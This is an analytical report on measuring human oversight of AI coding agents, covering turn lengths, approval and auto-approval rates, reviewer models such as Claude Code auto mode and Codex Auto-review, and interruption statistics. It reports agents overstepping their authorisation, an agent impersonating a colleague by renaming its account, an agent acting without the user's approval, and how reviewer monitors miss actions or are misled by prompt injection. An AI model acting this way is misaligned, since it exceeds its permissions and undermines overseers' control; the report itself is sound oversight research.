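Turns may also lengthen because people are setting larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person, using a small sample of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of active users who sent at least one request worth an hour or more of human work rose from 35.4 to 70.2 per cent. For requests worth eight hours or more, it rose from 2.1 to 25.6 per cent. Turn length also varies with the kind of task. Baumann and colleagues found that in SWE-chat, requests to write or change code led to turns nearly twice as long on average as requests to explain or test it. A team's turns could therefore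 lengthen when it moves from maintaining old code to building a new product, even if nobody has become less careful.

A session can be long because the agent is failing, since an agent that keeps retrying may take eighty operations over a task that needs twenty. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague for the location of some code. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account to the colleague's name and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported 81 times that it was still waiting for an answer. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Both happened before the long wait, so the run's duration and action count would not have helped an investigator find them.

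### Counting actions between human inputs

An organisation can avoid the distortions of speed and waiting by counting the actions an agent takes between human inputs. Tool calls are also easier to compare across products. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on the same tasks without a person present. Codex logged one completed turn per session however much work it did, so the researchers compared tool calls instead of turns.

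Each prompt in Claude Code leads to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). SWE-chat's totals for several agents give a similar average of just under nine tool calls per prompt. In Claude Code, the number varied with who made the decisions. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 when Claude made over 80 per cent of the decisions about what to do.

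A high number of actions per prompt does not necessarily mean poor supervision. A typical prompt from someone Claude rated as a novice at the task led to five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Sessions by people at intermediate level or above were also about twice as likely as novices' sessions to end in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests. Experts may let the agent do more on its own because their instructions are more precise.

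The best-known step count outside coding comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the original source of the finding that 68 per cent of deployed systems run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The survey covered 86 systems in production or pilot use, but every question was optional and only 60 respondents answered this one, so the figure represents about 41 systems and is not a percentage of all 86. The abstract gives the limit as "at most 10" steps and the main text as fewer than ten, so it is unclear how systems that run exactly ten were counted. In 47 per cent of the systems, a person intervened after fewer than five steps.

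Claude Code averages about ten actions per prompt, right at that limit, but the two figures measure different things. Pan and colleagues asked builders how their systems worked, and most of the teams they interviewed had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Anthropic counted the actions Claude Code took between messages from users, who could type at any time. A "step" in the survey may also contain several tool calls. Pan and colleagues collected the answers from July to October 2025, largely through events at the University of California, Berkeley, and their professional networks. They advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

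To assess risk, it is better to count only consequential actions (those on the organisation's list of hard-to-undo operations) that no person individually approved. Three hypothetical turns show how much the measures can differ.

| What the agent does | Length | Actions | Consequential actions without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a file and waits for a slow test suite | 45 min | 12 | 0 |
| Rewrites a module and publishes it to a shared server | 18 min | 150 | 1 |
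| Removes old customer records from a live database | 40 s | 4 | 3 |

An alert on turn length would flag the first turn, which is the safest, and miss the third. The same distinction changes the earlier calculation. If only 20 of a run's 1,000 actions could do harm, and each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing so, the run would have a 1 per cent chance of harm instead of 39 per cent.

This count still gives every listed action equal weight. Shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) make up more than 45 per cent of tool calls in SWE-chat, and a single one can delete 500 files or start a program that does. An organisation should therefore also record how many files, records or people each action affected, where the log allows it.

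### Turn length and METR's time horizon

Turn length often appears beside the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Anthropic compares METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own 99.9th percentile turn length of about 42 minutes. Baumann and colleagues similarly compare their 55 minutes with a later METR estimate of 12 hours.

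Turn length measures how long the agent runs, whereas METR's measure is based on how long the task would take a person. An agent might finish in 20 minutes a job that would take a programmer five hours, and the log would record a 20-minute turn. Another agent might spend three hours waiting for a build and do nothing that would take a person more than a minute. METR's tests also have no human interaction or real-world consequences, while a turn in daily use ends whenever the agent asks a question or the user stops it.

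Jellyfish Research conflates time horizon with running time when it uses METR's finding that the length of tasks doubles every seven months to predict that agents will be able to run for four hours on a single task by the end of 2026. METR measures task length in hours of human work, and a growing time horizon does not imply longer running times, since a better model may do harder tasks and do them faster. The usage figures closest to METR's are the task sizes that Johnston and colleagues estimated, which are also in hours of human work but cover the tasks people requested rather than those a model completed.

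### The case for a deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from its data that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Its first argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly from October to January, whereas they should have jumped with each new model if capability alone set their length. Anthropic thinks this suggests that users gradually trusted the agent with more work, and that existing models could already handle more than they were given.

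Smooth growth is weak evidence for this, because a seven-day rolling average softens sudden changes and people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do. Other accounts also show less steady growth. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, describes Anthropic's curve as dipping early in 2026 and rebounding with the release of Opus 4.6. In Jellyfish Research's figures, the 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.7 spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90, within the 70 to 100 minutes typical of Opus 4.6. This could reflect users testing a new model's limits, or a few early users with unusual projects.

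Anthropic's second argument uses data from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is encouraging, but the models and the product also changed during those months. People may have granted more autonomy as the agent improved, so the result is weak evidence about how much capacity remained unused. Claude also judged which tasks were hardest and whether they had succeeded.

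The third argument is the comparison with METR. Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not attempt to reason across the two measures, but its main text concludes that together they suggest the freedom models get lags behind what they can handle. Following the footnote is safer, since short turns may simply mean that most requests are small. A one-line correction does not need five hours of work. Some of the gap may also have closed since February, given how many Codex users were sending day-long tasks by May.

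A larger difficulty is that a model said to handle five-hour tasks may still fail half of them, and METR's figure does not measure how much harm those failures would do in a live system. Pan and colleagues found that builders deliberately limited how much their agents could do on their own because they valued reliability and control over extra capability. For those teams, the gap between what an agent is able to do and what it is allowed to do is a safety margin. OpenAI had to pause a model that could work for very long periods while the company built better safeguards, which is a reason to keep such a margin.

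Higher output from long turns does not settle the question either. Jellyfish Research reports that turns in the top 0.1 per cent produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as turns below the 90th percentile. But those long turns lasted at least 94 minutes, while the median turn lasted one minute, so their output per minute was probably lower. Longer turns may also produce more because people give agents more time on larger jobs.

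Anthropic's evidence supports the modest claim that how long agents run depends on users' habits and choice of tasks as well as the model's ability. To establish that agents could safely have more freedom, researchers would need to randomly vary how long agents work between human checks, with the same model and mix of tasks, and compare the finished work and any damage the agents caused.

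## Reading approval and auto-approval rates

An agent can rarely work for an hour without human input unless most of its actions skip the permission prompt. Bypass mode, allow-rules, sandboxes and reviewer models all raise the auto-approval rate by removing prompts, but they carry very different risks.

Suppose an agent is about to run `python cleanup.py`, a script that is meant to delete old test files but will also delete a folder outside the project.

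| Arrangement | What happens | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode | The script runs and deletes both | Nothing, unless the whole machine is disposable |
| Allow-rule for all Python commands | The script runs and deletes both | Nothing, for any command that starts with `python` |
| Sandbox limited to the project | The script runs but cannot delete the outside folder | The sandbox's boundary |
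| Reviewer model | The reviewer approves or blocks the command before it runs | The reviewer's judgement |

In the earlier calculation of expected harm, bypass mode and allow-rules set the chance of blocking, c, to zero for the actions they cover. A sandbox also leaves c at zero for actions inside it but lowers the possible damage, s. With a reviewer model, c depends on how good the reviewer is. An auto-approval share of 90 per cent therefore means little without a breakdown by bypass mode, allow-rules, sandbox and reviewer model.

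Bypass mode exists in several products. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators turn off bypass mode in the Copilot command-line agent and in VS Code, where users also call it "yolo mode".

A user's approval setting does not always show whether a person or a model approved an action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a study of five commercial agents, found that Claude sometimes used a reviewer model without telling the user, even when the user had set a tool to "Needs approval". In one case, Claude created an email draft without asking. A log that recorded only the setting would have wrongly indicated that a person approved the draft.

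### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a project's version history. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those that match a pattern and proposes to delete them.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks each proposed action in a fixed order. The user's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule prompts the user, and a narrow allow rule lets the action run. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. Reading and edits inside the project folder then go ahead without review, with a few exceptions, such as writes to protected files. Everything else goes to the reviewer model. In the example,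 the agent can list the branches immediately but needs the reviewer's approval to delete them.

In the March 2026 version, the reviewer worked in two stages. First, a fast filter gave a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flagged an action, the model reviewed the same material again and reasoned at length before deciding. Auto mode would block the deletion because the request was vague, the action was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Claude then receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

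The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue the reviewer into approving an action. It also removes tool results to protect the reviewer from prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in a file or web page). A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them.

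With this design, the reviewer cannot see what an existing script will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, a common command for rebuilding a program. Depending on a file in the project, it may delete only temporary files or the entire source code. They tested six existing approval systems, including auto mode, on 102 tasks where the danger was inside a tool the agent had to run. Harm occurred in 35 to 94 per cent of the tasks, depending on the system. Their own system runs each command in a restorable sandbox and shows the reviewer what changed. With it, harm occurred in 7.8 per cent of the tasks.

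The researchers built both this set of tasks and the system that did best on it, and they hid the danger in the tasks on purpose. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer and another company's model as the agent. The results therefore show a weakness in reviewing commands by their text, but not how often Anthropic's own reviewer fails.

### Auto mode's error rates

For the March results, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real overreaching actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee authorised. It missed 17 per cent of them, which is consistent with nine misses. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true miss rate would then be roughly 9 to 30 per cent.

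The interval covers only chance variation. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing from the test. If those cases are also harder for a model to spot, the true miss rate is higher.

Anthropic could have made the reviewer stricter. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6 per cent of the overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. Adding the second stage reduced those needless blocks to 0.4 per cent and more than doubled the misses. (No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6 per cent, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

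In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" had asked for tidier proposed changes but had not agreed to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement on bypass mode but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

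Since March, the reviewer's default model has changed from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has strengthened the reviewer after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent, though both figures include attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. The article gives no new miss rate for real overreaching actions, so the 17 per cent remains the most relevant figure, although it describes an older version of the reviewer.

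### How Codex's Auto-review decides

Codex's reviewer has a narrower job because the sandbox handles most actions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when the agent asks for something outside the sandbox, such as network access or a file in another folder, Codex sends the request to a second agent instead of a person. If the second agent refuses, the first must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that was refused, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may still refuse it.

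Unlike auto mode's reviewer, this reviewer receives relevant tool results, so it may see a script's contents if the main agent has read the script. Hostile text in those results can also reach it. The reviewer can look things up too, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) reports OpenAI's test results. The table lists them beside Anthropic's March figures, with catch rates converted to miss rates.

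| Reviewer | Test | Result | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Real overreaching actions | 17% missed | 52 |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% missed | 1,000 |
| Auto mode | Ordinary employee activity | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked | 10,000 |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overreaching actions | 9.7% missed | Not given |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% missed | Not given |
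| Auto-review | Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 3.9% missed | Not given |
| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox | 0.9% refused | Not given |

OpenAI used invented cases and Anthropic used real ones, so the 9.7 and 17 per cent figures do not show that Auto-review is better at stopping overreach. Without OpenAI's sample sizes, outsiders cannot calculate how uncertain its rates are. The MonitoringBench test was also easier to pass, because the reviewer succeeded if it would have refused at least one action in a run. The prompt-injection result covers three kinds of attack, and the miss rate rises to 9.8 per cent when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says that most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block.

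Auto-review evaluates only requests to leave the sandbox, so it never examines damage that an agent does inside the sandbox. During testing, OpenAI also found cases where someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review offers no guarantee against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 720 prompt-injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, whereas 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03 per cent succeeded under full access, which removes both the sandbox and the reviewer, so the drop to 5.83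 per cent reflects both. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

### How the denominator changes the rate

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and refused seven. Dividing by reviewed actions or by all actions gives two approval rates:

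713 ÷ 720 = 99.0 per cent

9,993 ÷ 10,000 = 99.93 per cent

The second rate counts all 9,280 unreviewed actions as approved. The two approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the refusal rates, 0.97 and 0.07 per cent, differ 14-fold. An organisation that compared its own rate for reviewed actions with OpenAI's rate for all actions could wrongly conclude that its reviewer was unusually strict.

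A change in the sandbox can also move the reviewer's approval rate without changing the rate for all actions. OpenAI advises customers to add narrow permissions for folders they use often, so that routine work does not need review. Suppose this removes 600 of the 713 approved requests from review. The reviewer now approves 113 of 120, or 94.2 per cent, while the rate for all actions is still 99.93 per cent. The reviewer's approval rate has fallen by almost five percentage points, although the agent took the same actions and the reviewer refused the same seven.

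Counting blocks by session can be misleading too. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block by auto mode. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is doing real work. But if the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, the chance of at least one wrong block in a session of 26 harmless actions is:

1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10 per cent

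False alarms alone could therefore produce a figure like Gusto's. Someone would have to read the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

### How often people approve

In February, Anthropic reported that full auto-approval rose from about 20 per cent of newer users' sessions to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. This rise came before auto mode existed, so it reflects people removing prompts through settings such as bypass mode rather than handing decisions to a reviewer model.

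The rise does not necessarily mean that individuals became more permissive. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it 152 days later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five or more a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start.

Anthropic published a wider set of figures in August, when it announced the new default.

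| Measure | Rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts approved | 97% | Prompts |
| Plans rejected | 39% | Plans presented for approval |
| Created an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users, June 2026 |
| Used bypass mode or chose "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | Users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |

In March, Anthropic had reported that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts. The company does not give the period or sample behind either figure, so the difference does not show that approval rose.

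The 62 per cent figure is hard to interpret because it combines people who turned off nearly all prompts with people who stopped just one from recurring. The 25 per cent figure measures exposure more clearly, although a few frequent users could account for many of those sessions, and some of the sessions may have run in isolated environments.

The allow-rules are often very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent of users allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow programs such as Python, which can do almost anything the user can do. It is unclear whether these percentages refer to all active command-line users or only to the 49.5 per cent who created a rule. The share of active users who have given an agent nearly unlimited permission is 48 per cent in the first case and about 24 per cent (0.48 × 49.5) in the second. Trębacz and colleagues also found "a sizable minority" of OpenAI's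 own staff allowing every command that begins with `python`. One person had pre-approved a command that starts another Codex agent with no approvals.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission prompts, and suggests that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. When a user rejects a plan in Claude Code, the agent stays in planning mode and the user can explain what to change, so a rejection may be an ordinary step in designing the work. One of the options for approving a plan starts the work in auto mode, so hundreds of actions may follow without anyone approving them individually.

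### Why a high approval rate cannot identify a careful reviewer

Suppose two people each answer 10,000 permission requests, of which ten are dangerous. Each refuses 290 harmless requests, perhaps because the agent chose the wrong file or because they wanted to do the step themselves. One person also refuses nine of the dangerous requests, and the other refuses one.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
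|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused | 290 | 290 |
| Requests approved | 9,701 | 9,709 |
| Approval rate | 97.01% | 97.09% |
| Dangerous requests approved | 1 | 9 |

The careless reviewer lets nine times as many dangerous actions through, but the approval rates differ by only 0.08 percentage points. If d is the share of requests that are dangerous, c the reviewer's catch rate and f the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses, then:

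approval rate = 1 − [d × c + (1 − d) × f]

Here d is 0.001, so catching every dangerous request instead of none would lower the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Differences in how often people refuse harmless requests can easily hide a difference that small. A third person who refuses 400 harmless requests and approves all ten dangerous ones has an approval rate of 96 per cent and looks the most careful of the three.

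Collecting more data helps very little. Over 10,000 prompts, the standard error of a 97 per cent rate is about 0.17 percentage points, twice the gap between the first two reviewers. An analyst would need about 700,000 prompts from each reviewer to detect the gap reliably by the usual statistical standards. Even then, the analyst would not know whether the gap came from dangerous requests or harmless ones.

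A catch rate of one in ten is plausible, since 1,053 paid testers in an Anthropic experiment caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. That experiment is better evidence of inattention than the 97 per cent approval rate, from which Anthropic infers that many users approve prompts reflexively.

An organisation can learn more by reading the requests themselves, both refused and approved, to see what the reviewer caught and missed. A random sample of 500 approvals from the careless reviewer would probably contain none of the nine dangerous ones. If the organisation's list of hard-to-undo operations matched 100 of the 10,000 requests, including all ten dangerous ones, reading those 100 would distinguish this reviewer from a careful one.

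### When the default changes

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a preview for Team customers. Anthropic extended it to the Pro plan in May and to all Claude Code users on 10 July. From 14 August it was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another mode.

In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise and API customers and planned to make it their default within about a month. It has since done so. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan from version 2.1.283. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which its publishers checked against the product on 12 November, says the same. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code*, a release tracker, dates the earlier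 version 2.1.268 to 10 September, so the change for Enterprise customers came between 10 September and 12 November.

Manual mode is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, for scripted runs and for agents built with the SDK. Administrators can also turn auto mode off. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of the other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

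For Enterprise customers, the break depends on the installed version of Claude Code rather than the date. An employee who updated in September could have started sessions in auto mode while a colleague on an older version still answered prompts. Analysts can use the version and starting mode in the logs to tell which side of the break each session falls on.

A hypothetical team's agents take 1,000 actions a week. Before the team switches to auto mode, 600 of these run without a prompt, and staff approve 388 of the other 400. After the switch, auto mode makes nearly all the decisions. Ask rules or repeated blocks trigger only ten prompts, and staff approve six of them.

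| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | 400 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 60% |
| Actions without a human decision | 60% | 99% |

The prompts that remain after auto-approval are a different and more troublesome set, so the lower approval rate and high auto-approval share show neither that staff have become much stricter nor that they have almost stopped supervising. The people who still use manual mode are not a fair comparison either, since many of them chose to keep it.

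Auto mode can increase or reduce scrutiny, depending on what it replaces. Someone who switches from bypass mode now has a model checking the agent's actions. Someone with an allow-rule for every Python command also gains this check, because auto mode suspends that rule. But someone who used to read every prompt replaces their own careful review with a model that misses some dangerous actions. The company's auto-approval share would stay about the same for the person who left bypass mode and rise for the person who used to read every prompt.

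### Earned trust or lost scrutiny

Auto-approval increases as users gain experience. In February, Anthropic interpreted this as a "steady accumulation of trust", but noted that some people may have been changing a default they disliked. On the trust interpretation, people learn which tasks the agent does well and save their attention for the rest. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that at least some are still watching. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted or pushed back after about half of their prompts. Pushback can't prevent an action that has already run, so it is better evidence that users care about the result than that they control each step.

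By August, Anthropic was using the 97 per cent approval rate and the spread of broad allow-rules to argue that manual review had become a habit. Its February argument used a different measure, and people can trust an agent for good reasons and also approve its prompts without reading them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in both arguments, since the February one supports giving agents more freedom and the August one supports its new default.

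*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, provides the best independent evidence for lost scrutiny. It found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the rest, but the sample is too small to tell whether the two groups really differ. Careful code review therefore does not show that a developer also reads permission prompts.

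The survey found no tendency for developers who granted agents more autonomy to report more safeguards in any of the 110 combinations it tested. Such a tendency would be expected if developers gave agents more freedom only after putting other protections in place. In 48 of 77 combinations of development task and action type, developers who granted more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often.

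Respondents seemed somewhat selective about what they approved. Only 21 per cent often approved access to secrets or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36 per cent for internet access and connected tools. But these figures are self-reported, and the researchers recruited volunteers through social media and a paid survey site. They also surveyed each person only once, so the results cannot show whether anyone's scrutiny declined over time.

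Following the same people over time would separate a change in behaviour from a change in who uses the product. If the agent is earning people's trust, auto-approval should grow first in tasks where the agent has a good record, while people continue to review database changes and other actions that are hard to undo. Auto-approval should also fall after the agent makes a serious mistake. If people are checking less carefully, auto-approval should spread to every kind of action regardless of the agent's record, and people should catch fewer dangerous requests as they gain experience.

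The survey offers a little evidence on how mistakes relate to approval. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported knowing of none. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. However, most of these developers may only have heard about somebody else's problem, which is weaker evidence than an error in their own project would be.

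Harm is harder to compare between the two modes. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not show how common harm was overall. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

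The default changed in stages, which allows a fairer comparison. Many users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans moved to auto mode in August, while Enterprise customers kept the manual default for at least another four weeks. Anthropic could compare how harm per consequential action changed in the two groups over those weeks. If it rose more among the users who moved, manual approval had been preventing damage that auto mode missed.

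## Reading intervention rates

When an agent takes most of its actions without asking for approval, people control it mainly by stopping it, correcting its work afterwards or taking over the task. Organisations often count all three in one intervention rate, although they happen at different stages of the work and prevent different problems.

In one session from SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection of coding-agent sessions, a user asked the agent to update a README file, but it started running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. If the settings had been different or the user had reacted more slowly, the same mistake would have left a different entry in the log.

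| Event | What it would look like here | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The user declines the installation command at a permission prompt | The command itself |
| Interruption | The user stops the agent while it is installing | Later actions in the turn |
| Pushback | The agent finishes, and the user points out that it did the wrong job | Nothing already done, though it may lead to a repair |
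| Takeover | The user gives up on the agent and edits the README by hand | Further agent actions on the task |
| Agent-initiated stop | The agent asks whether it should install the program | Anything the user rules out in reply |

A takeover often doesn't appear in the agent's log, because the person opens the file and edits it directly. SWE-chat captures some of these edits by comparing what the agent wrote with what the developer saved. Users dropped about 30 per cent of the agents' lines before committing the code.

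### Rates per turn, session and action

Anthropic found that people with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced people interrupted it in about 9 per cent. But among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in late 2025. These results do not conflict, because the percentages compare customers with different amounts of experience, while the staff figures cover one company over time and may include other kinds of intervention besides interruptions.

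Even within one team, the rates per turn and per session can move in opposite directions, because:

interventions per session = interventions per turn × turns per session

Suppose a team starts giving its agent larger tasks, so each session has fewer turns but each turn contains more actions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per session | 60 | 20 |
| Actions per turn | 5 | 20 |
| Interruptions per session | 3 | 2 |
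| Interruptions per turn | 5% | 10% |
| Interruptions per 100 actions | 1 | 0.5 |

The team could truthfully report that its interruption rate fell by a third, doubled or halved, depending on how it calculates the rate. The rate per session is the best guide to how much work the agent creates for people. The rate per action comes closer to measuring exposure, because the agent now takes 200 actions for each interruption instead of 100.

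Larger turns may also explain part of the rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent of turns. If new users' turns contained five actions and experienced users' turns contained 12, as novices' and experts' turns did in Anthropic's later study, interruptions would have fallen from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. This is only an illustration, since someone can be an expert at a task but new to Claude Code.

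Anthropic's explanation is that users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users mostly review each action before it runs, so they can refuse a bad command and seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users auto-approve more and step in when something goes wrong. Interruptions may therefore have replaced refusals without users watching more closely. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

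In SWE-chat, users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5 per cent of turns, and the rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. These developers chose to install a specialised logging tool, so many of them were probably experienced, yet their rate is closer to that of Anthropic's new users than to that of its experienced users. This is a reason to doubt that experience alone determines how often people interrupt.

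### Why people interrupt

Anthropic published five common reasons for interruptions, which Claude identified from the sessions.

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deployment | 7% |
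| To change the requirements | 5% |

None of these groups is specifically about danger. Some of the corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but preventing the deletion of a database would look the same in the table as correcting a file name. The other 32 per cent of interruptions fall outside the five groups, so the share that prevented harm is unknown.

Many interruptions depend on the product's speed or the user's plans. If a faster version of Claude Code prevented every interruption in the second group, a rate of 9 per cent would fall to about 7.5 per cent, even if the agent made as many dangerous mistakes as before. The 14 per cent of interruptions in which users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves are closer to takeovers, and some followed good work.

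Interruptions are also disproportionately common just after the agent presents a finished plan. In SWE-chat, presenting a plan was the agent's last action before 14.7 per cent of interruptions, although it made up only 0.1 per cent of all tool calls. At this point the user can change direction before the agent edits any code. Some of these interruptions may be plan rejections, so an organisation that counts plan rejections separately should check that it does not count them twice.

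### What pushback measures

Users in SWE-chat pushed back after 45.7 per cent of turns, ten times as often as they interrupted. Baumann and colleagues count a change of requirements partway through a task as a correction, which is a form of pushback. A user who asks for a blue page, gets one and then decides on a different design may therefore raise the pushback rate even though the agent made no mistake.

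A small language model classified the prompts. Two researchers independently labelled 90 prompts as pushback or not, and agreed on 94 per cent of them. The model matched the agreed human labels on 79 of 100 prompts. If it made errors at the same rate across the whole collection, all in the same direction, the true pushback rate could be as low as 25 per cent or as high as 67 per cent. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, so the true rate is probably much closer to 46 per cent, but small differences between teams or months could be due to the model's errors.

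The rate also depends heavily on the type of work. It reached 74 per cent for prompts about the visible parts of a website or app, where people can see at once that something looks wrong. Users can push back often and still get a good result. Another model gave 87.5 per cent of the sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100, although the collection does not include work that users abandoned completely.

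### How often agents stop to ask

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude is somewhat aware of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Baumann and colleagues found the reverse. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0 to 3.2 per cent of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent. The researchers call the gap between their results and Anthropic's surprising.

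Different definitions could explain much of it. Baumann and colleagues link these stops to a Claude Code tool called AskUserQuestion, which presents the user with structured options. A count of calls to that tool would miss a question that the agent writes in ordinary text at the end of a turn. Anthropic had Claude read the sessions, so it could include such questions. Its list of reasons for stopping is also broad:

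| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Agents were seeking approval for an action in only 11 per cent of these stops, so a high rate of agent-initiated stops is weak evidence that an agent checks with someone before doing something dangerous.

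The mix of people and tasks may explain some of the difference. Agents in SWE-chat asked questions in 6.8 per cent of turns that began with a request to write or change code, but in only 2.7 per cent of those that began with a request to explain or test it. The most common type of user in SWE-chat gave precise technical instructions, which leave an agent less to ask about. Changes in Claude's models over 2026 are a less likely explanation, because the SWE-chat rate was roughly stable from January and Anthropic's study ran into early 2026.

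Product features also affect how often an agent asks. Anthropic mentions Plan Mode, in which Claude Code works out a plan with the user before it edits anything. Users can also install skills, which are reusable instructions that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. Some skills include instructions to proceed without asking.

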